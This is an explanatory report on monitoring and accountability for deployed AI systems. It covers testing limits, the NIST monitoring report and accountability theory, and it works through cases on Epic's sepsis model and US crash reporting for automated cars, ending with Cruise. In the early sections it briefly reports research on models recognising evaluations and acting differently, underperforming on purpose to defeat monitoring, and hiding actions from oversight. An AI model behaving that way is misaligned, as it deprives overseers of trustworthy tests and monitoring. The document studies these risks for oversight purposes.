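# Monitoring and accountability for deployed AI systems as an alternative to trusting their stated capabilities

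## Why test results are not enough, and what monitoring and accountability involve

A hospital that buys an AI system, or a person who signs up for a chatbot, usually has little to go on except what the developer has published. The developer describes what the system can do and how reliably (its stated capabilities), and supports these claims with scores from tests it often designed and ran itself. Customers can seldom repeat the tests, may not know which cases they covered, and will use the system on other cases.

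Better testing would help the customer. It would also help to rely less on the developer's word, by having someone measure how the system behaves once people are using it, keep records of what it did, tell others when it fails, and identify a person or organisation that must answer for the harm. The measuring is called post-deployment monitoring, and the duty to answer is called accountability. Both involve the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as the hospital. The hospital knows what happened to its patients, which the developer may never learn, but it may not know what the developer changed in the last update.

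### Where testing runs out

Developers now commonly run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a system before its release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these evaluations as valuable but inherently limited, because most take place in controlled conditions. Real users phrase requests in ways no tester thought of, supply messier data and connect the system to other software. One sepsis warning system in American hospitals performed worse on real patients than its maker had said.

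The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model typically chooses each next word by a weighted random draw, so a correct answer to a test question shows that the system can get it right, but not that it will. This problem is worse for agents, systems that carry out a task by taking actions with tools over many steps, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. Systems can also drift, meaning that their inputs or performance change over time after release. Because patients change, vendors add features, and developers replace the underlying model, a test score describes only one version of a system at one date.

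Some models recognise when they are being tested. Safety benchmarks rely on the assumption that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this assumption silent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state had reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge had scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema could not tell from Anthropic's figures how much the recognition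 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this kind of awareness, allows for both possibilities. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but giving them an objective for the test changed their performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the objective was correct. The tests made the models look less safe than they were in use, which is reassuring about those models but means the tests did not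 accurately reflect their safety in use.

Someone has to look at real use to find out whether a test score is too high or too low. Beam's developer made a modest attempt in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), comparing how often the model's responses in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic mentioned being in a test. The levels were similar except in one evaluation, which tested attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The developer cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

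### What a clean test run can show

Even a perfectly realistic test has a limit, and it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability $p$, independently of every other use, and testers run $n$ trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so the result rules large values out. By the usual convention of 95% confidence, the largest value that survives is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

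$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, that means anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one failure occurs.

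This is the favourable case, because it assumes that the trials resemble the uses. Suppose instead that a system fails only under a condition that arises once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand realistic trials would have about a 10% chance of including that condition at all. With 10 million uses a day, it would arise about 100 times daily. Deployment provides a far larger sample than any test, but this helps to find failures only if somebody can recognise them.

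Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a skin-cancer classifier whose developer expects 94% accuracy. A patient with a wrong result cannot refute that claim, because it allows for 6 wrong results in 100. Refuting it requires counting errors across many patients. At 94% accuracy, a hospital should expect about 60 errors among 1,000 patients, and chance alone would seldom push the number past 75. A hospital that counts 90 therefore has good reason to think the claim does not hold for its patients. But to count errors, the hospital must know the right answers, from biopsies or from what happened to patients later. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because in live use they often arrive late, are expensive or never come.

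### From observation to responsibility

The alternative to taking a developer's word can be described as a series of steps, each using the results of the one before. Someone observes the system in use, records what it did, reports failures, investigates them, corrects the cause, and settles who is responsible for the harm.

A developer's stated capabilities give observers a standard to check a deployed system against, but only if they are specific, such as an error rate on a particular kind of case rather than "highly accurate." Monitors, which are programs or people that review a system's activity and raise alerts, do much of the observing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers layer them: fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers review whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews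 of stored records look for patterns that neither would catch. Automated monitoring still leaves gaps. The paper cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, so monitoring also includes giving people a way to report problems, such as a complaints address.

Recording requires deciding beforehand which observations to keep. The basic tool is the log, a stored, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. An agent's final output explains little, so an investigator will also want to see its intermediate actions, the permissions it held and any changes to its instructions. The investigator will also want to know who approved the deployment, which safeguards were in place and who altered them. If the log's contents could harm whoever keeps it, outsiders have reason to want a tamper-evident log, in which any later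 change to a record can be detected.

A report can include only what was recorded, and it also depends on a shared definition of what should be reported. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Official and private definitions differ on whether to count near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. Two organizations using these different definitions could honestly report different totals for the same hospital over the same year.

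Investigators work back from the report to the records, so they need access to those records, sometimes at several companies. They have to establish which system carried out the action and whose system it was, which is called attribution. The law may restrict their access, since logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent. People then need to know the cause of a failure before they can correct it. If a classifier misses tumours, the cause determines whether to retrain it, withdraw it, or teach the clinic to take sharper photographs.

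Assigning responsibility requires the findings of all the earlier steps and a body with the power to demand an answer. Logs can show which engineer removed a safeguard and when, but it takes courts, regulators and contracts to settle whether the engineer, the employer or the hospital should pay.

### What NIST found out about monitoring

Practice lags well behind this scheme. Rao and colleagues catalogue the difficulties in NIST AI 800-4, a report published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 invited outsiders and one with 157 attendees. About 200 of the participants were outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from 87 papers in the same way. This is a sound method for learning what practitioners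 struggle with, but it cannot show how common a problem is or how much harm it does. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the anonymous quotations come from notes.

The report defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, of a system that is at least partly in operation. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider matters such as economic trends. It includes both an automatic alarm that fires within a second and a field study that lasts a year. The report draws six categories from the workshops and the literature.

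| Category | What it measures | An example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting when a model has become stale |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Downtime during particular kinds of task |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How well people and the system perform together over time |
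| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether a model underperforms on purpose to defeat monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Whether use stays within the model company's acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Which side effects of use are visible from the system, and which are not |

The skin-cancer count belongs to the first category. The workshop participants focused proportionally more on human factors, and less on security, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that research has neglected human factors, such as how people change their behaviour after months of working with a system.

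The most general gap participants raised was the lack of trusted standards. They did not know which tools anyone had vetted, what to measure, or what to do when they found an anomaly. Companies also have trouble getting information from one another. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back, and the deployer often cannot see inside the model. Logs are spread across different firms' machines. Drift is hard to detect, qualified staff are scarce, and reviewing long agent tasks is expensive.

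Money explains part of this. Workshop participants said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will build it, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad. The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The question applies to the whole approach, because if the developer alone watches the system, keeps the logs and decides what to disclose, the customer has to trust the developer's monitoring instead of its tests. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments collect data on where companies build models into products, how people use them and what incidents follow, and link these sources, as information-sharing arrangements in other industries do.

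### Why someone should have to answer

A company could monitor its AI systems in NIST's sense without anyone being accountable for what they do. As early as 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was declining as institutions handed decisions to computers, and she described four barriers that caused the decline. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers in 2022 to see how they apply to machine learning.

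On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Accountable people step forward and answer for such harms. Accountability is broader than liability, the legal duty to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists Nissenbaum among the writers who shifted attention from who pays to who answers. Each barrier hides the cause or the fault, or lets someone be to blame without having to answer for the harm.

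Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a computer system that when it causes harm, no one person is clearly the cause. Machine learning makes this worse because one group frames the problem, another gathers data, and a third trains the model, which may itself be built on another company's general-purpose model. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm through all these contributions a solvable technical problem, and doing so mostly requires good records.

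"Bugs" are another barrier. If everyone accepts software errors as a fact of nature, nobody is at fault for them, and they become, in Nissenbaum's phrase, the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". In 1996 that was often just an excuse, but it is more plausible today because a statistical model has an expected error rate. If the skin-cancer classifier meets its promised 94%, the developer can call every mistake expected. If it falls well short, the developer can blame a bug and not mention poor design or a change in the patients. Fixing a baseline in advance and counting results against it removes the second excuse but not the first, so someone still has to decide whether 6 wrong results in 100 are acceptable for this purpose.

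People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but had no intent. Cooper and colleagues think that calling systems "intelligent" has made this more tempting, and they object even to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it treats the algorithm as the accountable party.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies own and profit from their products, but their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what those products do. Fixing this requires a law or a customer with enough bargaining power to refuse those terms, because logging cannot change who is liable.

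Cooper and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a journalist, when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself, take questions and possibly face sanctions. Anyone setting up such a relationship has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Publishing information is not enough on this view, because a company can publish a great deal without being obliged to answer anyone's questions.

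The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of trust. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. By this definition, AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, because software is not a peer and makes no promises. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, similarly objects to the view of the European Commission's expert group on AI that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI, because it attributes human moral activities to a machine. On Bryson's view, "trust" would be the wrong word in the slogan "trust but verify", which is familiar from debates over state AI laws.

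Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it for accountability. To critics who say AI is too complex or too autonomous for that, Bryson answers that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than any software. A software company should likewise log who wrote what code, when and why, document its tests, and monitor the product in use. If harm follows, the company should be liable unless it can prove that it took this care, so the burden of proof falls on the party that has the records. The AI system itself should never count as the responsible party or as a legal person, since legal personhood would make it "the ultimate shell company". Legal penalties deter people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or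 standing, and a machine does not suffer these losses in any comparable way.

Bryson's premise that we can know how likely a system is to perform its task holds for common failures but not for rare ones. Under the rule of three, nobody knows before release whether the rate of a rare failure is 3 in 10,000 or zero. The argument about who should be held responsible still holds, and is if anything stronger, because the customer could not have known the rate either. But it depends on enforcement, a condition Bryson put in the title of a 2020 follow-up post: "No one should buy AI if governments won't enforce liability."

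### Harm that nobody can undo

Accountability comes too late for the victims of irreversible harm, since neither compensation nor a detailed log can bring back a patient who has died. The problem grows with the size of the harm, because a company can pay out no more than it has, and the prospect of liability loses its force when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Correction can also fail when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may then copy and run them. A NIST workshop participant called such models "impossible to retract". Someone who worries mainly about disasters will conclude that the effort belongs before release, in stricter tests or in a decision not to release.

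Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this. Rao and colleagues present monitoring as a complement to pre-deployment evaluation, with findings from real use helping to improve the tests, and neither Nissenbaum nor Bryson tells developers to test less. Some monitoring also works in real time. A filter can stop a harmful output before it reaches anybody, and some safeguards for agents block a suspicious action or roll it back. Slower kinds of monitoring can still give early warning. The fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, which 10,000 trials would probably miss, would occur about 100 times on the first day if the system were used 10 million times that day. If most of those occurrences are mild, the developer has a chance to repair the fault before it kills someone.

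Mild failures can warn of serious ones only if they happen first and somebody collects reports of them. Mature high-risk industries build near-miss reporting into their safety systems, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Some failures may also have no mild version. An agent that hides what it is doing until it can do serious damage would leave few warnings, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

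AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, is based on a study in which the institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. The institute concluded that current oversight methods largely work on current systems, but identified more than twenty ways they could stop working. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring an AI system's actions and blocking the dangerous ones will be enough to prevent harm, or whether developers will need much stronger evidence about a model before they let anyone use it.

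## A sepsis warning system that performed worse than its maker said

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but doctors often recognise sepsis late because its early signs resemble those of other illnesses. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want software that detects it sooner.

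Epic Systems built a sepsis warning tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, into its electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that combined facts from a patient's record, including orders for antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score about every 15 minutes.

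Epic's documents reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, a claim specific enough for others to check. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and a coin toss would have 0.5.

### What the Michigan researchers found

The check began at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, where Professor Karandeep Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Singh noticed how little vendors disclosed about their AI tools. Michigan Medicine had licensed Epic's model, but nobody had validated it independently.

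Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They compared these cases with the scores the model had produced at the time and found an AUC of 0.63. They published the result in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021.

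A score triggers an alert only when it reaches a threshold that each hospital sets. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, 33% of sepsis cases triggered an alert (the model's sensitivity), and 83% of hospital stays without sepsis triggered none (its specificity).

Even with a specificity of 83%, the model raises more false alerts than correct ones because most hospital patients do not have sepsis. In 1,000 stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the model catches 33% of those, or about 23. It also raises false alerts in 17% of the other 930 stays, or about 158.

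| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of 181 alerts are right, or about one in eight. This share is the positive predictive value, and the researchers' exact count put it at 12%. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of stays with sepsis, then

$\text{positive predictive value} = \dfrac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$

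When $p$ is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because a small error rate among many healthy patients produces more alerts than a good detection rate among a few sick ones. The same model would be right in 66% of its alerts if half of all patients had sepsis, but in only about 4% if 2% had it. Even a better tool, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, would be wrong in six alerts out of ten at Michigan's rate of sepsis.

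Because sepsis is rare, the absence of an alert also seems more informative than it is. A patient without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis, but a doctor who assumed that nobody had sepsis would have been right 93% of the time.

The model helps patients most when it finds cases that staff would otherwise miss. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, not 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, as news reports said. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model failed to flag, about 60% received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 whom neither the model nor the staff caught in time. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. That is better than 7% but still poor, and staff had to deal with alerts on 18% of all stays.

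### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. It also said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic presented the 183 patients as a benefit, saying a hospital using the model in real time would probably have identified them.

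The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more. Raising the threshold also would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The argument about tuning is better, because a formula fitted to other hospitals' patients may need adjusting. But customers had read that the AUC was 0.76 to 0.83, and at Michigan it was 0.63.

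Singh and Epic had counted different things, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's words, Epic had built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". A model trained on clinicians' reactions can score well by detecting that a clinician has already responded to the patient.

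Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the timing of the scores affected the model's accuracy, using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic had claimed. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, it fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result. When they then removed every score that came after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Staff had acted before the patient met the definition in 85% of sepsis stays. Part of the drop may reflect the thinner records available early in a stay, but any early warning has to be based on those records.

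A weak predictor can still help if it prompts somebody to look at a patient. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University, which found that Epic's system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Another study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) distrust that result in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, because the study relied on billing codes and staff on the lookout for sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases. The Michigan study shows that the model was much worse at detecting sepsis than its customers had reason to expect, but not that it harmed anyone.

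### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper's criticism cannot have been the original reason. The changes still addressed much of the criticism. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and failing organs, and replaced the regression formula with a set of decision trees. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from internal documents that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients.

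Independent tests of version 2 are much more favourable. Those in the table below all use a form of the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold that catches about 60% of cases. The 2021 study used a different definition, so its row is only roughly comparable.

| Test | Setting | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study, 2021 | Version 1, one health system | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
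| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, tuned locally, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, trained locally, nine hospitals | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, not tuned, three hospitals | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The largest of these tests, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026), covered 227,091 patient visits. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers found similar or higher values. They also ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the new version performed better at every site.

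Most alerts are still false, as expected for a rare condition. A hospital would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Scores also aren't comparable between hospital systems. To catch 60% of cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

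The choice of measurement still matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the model in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. The usual method takes each patient's highest score or, for patients who developed sepsis, the highest score in the eight hours before onset. It gave an AUC of 0.86. But doctors do not know when sepsis will begin, so the researchers also tested, for each hour of each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

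Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated a mute of the same length, the hour-by-hour AUC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Their version had no local tuning. A tuned one might do better, but a hospital would have to test its own muting rule to know.

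### Detecting drift

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a STAT analysis that found the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had fallen significantly over time after its release. The cause was a change in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A hospital can look for such drift by comparing observed with expected errors, as in the skin-cancer example, but month after month. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases, and the hospital treats 50 cases of sepsis a month. It should expect to miss 20. Any single month will vary by chance, so a cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from month to month. If $O_t$ is the number of cases missed in month $t$, the running total is

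$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + O_t - 20 - 3)$

The 3 allows for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, so earlier good months cannot hide a later decline. The hospital investigates when the total reaches 10.

| Month | Cases missed | Observed ÷ expected | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 26 | 1.30 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.25 | 6 |
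| 6 | 26 | 1.30 | 9 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.30 | 12 |

No single month here is remarkable. Even if the model were working properly, chance alone would produce 26 or more missed cases in about one month in 17. But from month 3 to month 7 the hospital missed 127 cases where it expected 100, and chance would produce an excess that large over five months less than once in a thousand times. The chart signals in month 7. A lower limit would have made it signal sooner, but would also have caused more false alarms about the model.

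The chart depends on knowing which patients had sepsis, and the model's alerts can affect who is counted. Sepsis-3 requires that a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the case may count as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results and write that the problem has no standard solution. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version.

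Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model before anybody acted on its scores. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, the model ran for more than five months in 2024 without staff seeing its output. The researchers calculated its performance for each week and detected no drift. A silent test like this removes the influence of the alerts, but it has to end when the hospital starts using the model and needs to monitor it.

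### Who should have checked

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that customers could read the accuracy figures from its own tests. The Michigan researchers objected to a growing "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Reading Epic's figure would not have helped customers much, because it measured accuracy on a question about billing and treatment, which differed from the question doctors were asking.

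Hospitals could check the model's predictions because they treated the patients and eventually learned who had sepsis. In practice the checking fell to them, MedCity News (2021) reported, and Wong urged hospitals to run their own validation studies before deciding whether to deploy a model. Local results matter because the model performs better at some hospitals than others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once.

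Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally. Mass General Brigham used its own digital health staff to train the model on about 250,000 patient visits and test it on nearly 200,000 more. A small rural hospital has neither the staff for this work nor enough sepsis cases to tell whether poor results come from the model or from chance. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, doctors in California called on health systems to employ data scientists to check such models. They also warned that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to check, which would shift responsibility back to developers to publish their results or share code and data.

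Correction has also been slow. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. That was four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released a better model.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, did not review Epic's tool before hospitals began using it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no review was necessary and that no formal system tracked the tool's safety or performance across hospitals. Michigan's discovery therefore reached other hospitals through a medical journal. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device.

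The FDA explained its current reading of that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the functions the FDA still treats as devices. An analysis in the National Law Review finds the text less clear, because the FDA deleted most of the language that automatically made software for time-critical decisions a device but left it in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

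Some developers do seek FDA clearance. The agency cleared a sepsis tool from the company Bayesian Health on April 30, 2026, nearly 14 months after receiving the application, as FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records. This procedure requires a developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Clearance means that the FDA has also reviewed the developer's evidence, but the review happens before the tool is used on most patients, and it cannot show whether the model has drifted since.

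The FDA acknowledged this gap in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), writing that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks behind many AI devices "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and companies which measures they use after deployment, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The request set no policy and covered only AI-enabled medical devices, so it excluded decision software that falls under the 2016 exemption.

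## Crash reporting for driverless cars and the Cruise case

No formal system collected reports of the patients Epic's sepsis model missed. Companies that put automated cars on American roads must report failures, at least those that end in a crash, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. This requirement began in June 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01. Before then, the agency's sources of timely crash reports were limited and varied by manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

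### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road at all times. The order applies to 106 named companies, including car makers, software suppliers and fleet operators, but not to individual owners.

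NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly led two other vehicles to collide. The driving automation system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story or customer complaint and the company has not verified the facts.

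| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

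A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. Companies can ask it to withhold three other items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened, which matters most to anyone trying to understand a crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives for 2021 to 2024 and found that nearly all had redactions and some were entirely blank. The researchers work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

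The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The 2025 amendment extended this to five days, introduced the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reporting and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version cut some reporting and did little about companies that underreport.

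In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, and mentions a plan to make the order a permanent regulation. Commenters had asked the agency to collect data on mileage and near misses and to require independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined, saying that verification would delay reports and burden companies, and that it could investigate further when a report raised concerns. It had relied on that kind of follow-up with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM).

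### How Cruise's omission came to light

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath. According to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise later said in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over.

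Cruise sent NHTSA two reports that left out the dragging, which violated the order's requirement to include post-crash details. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video of the crash that it had requested from the company. Cruise later added details to its reports on four other crashes.

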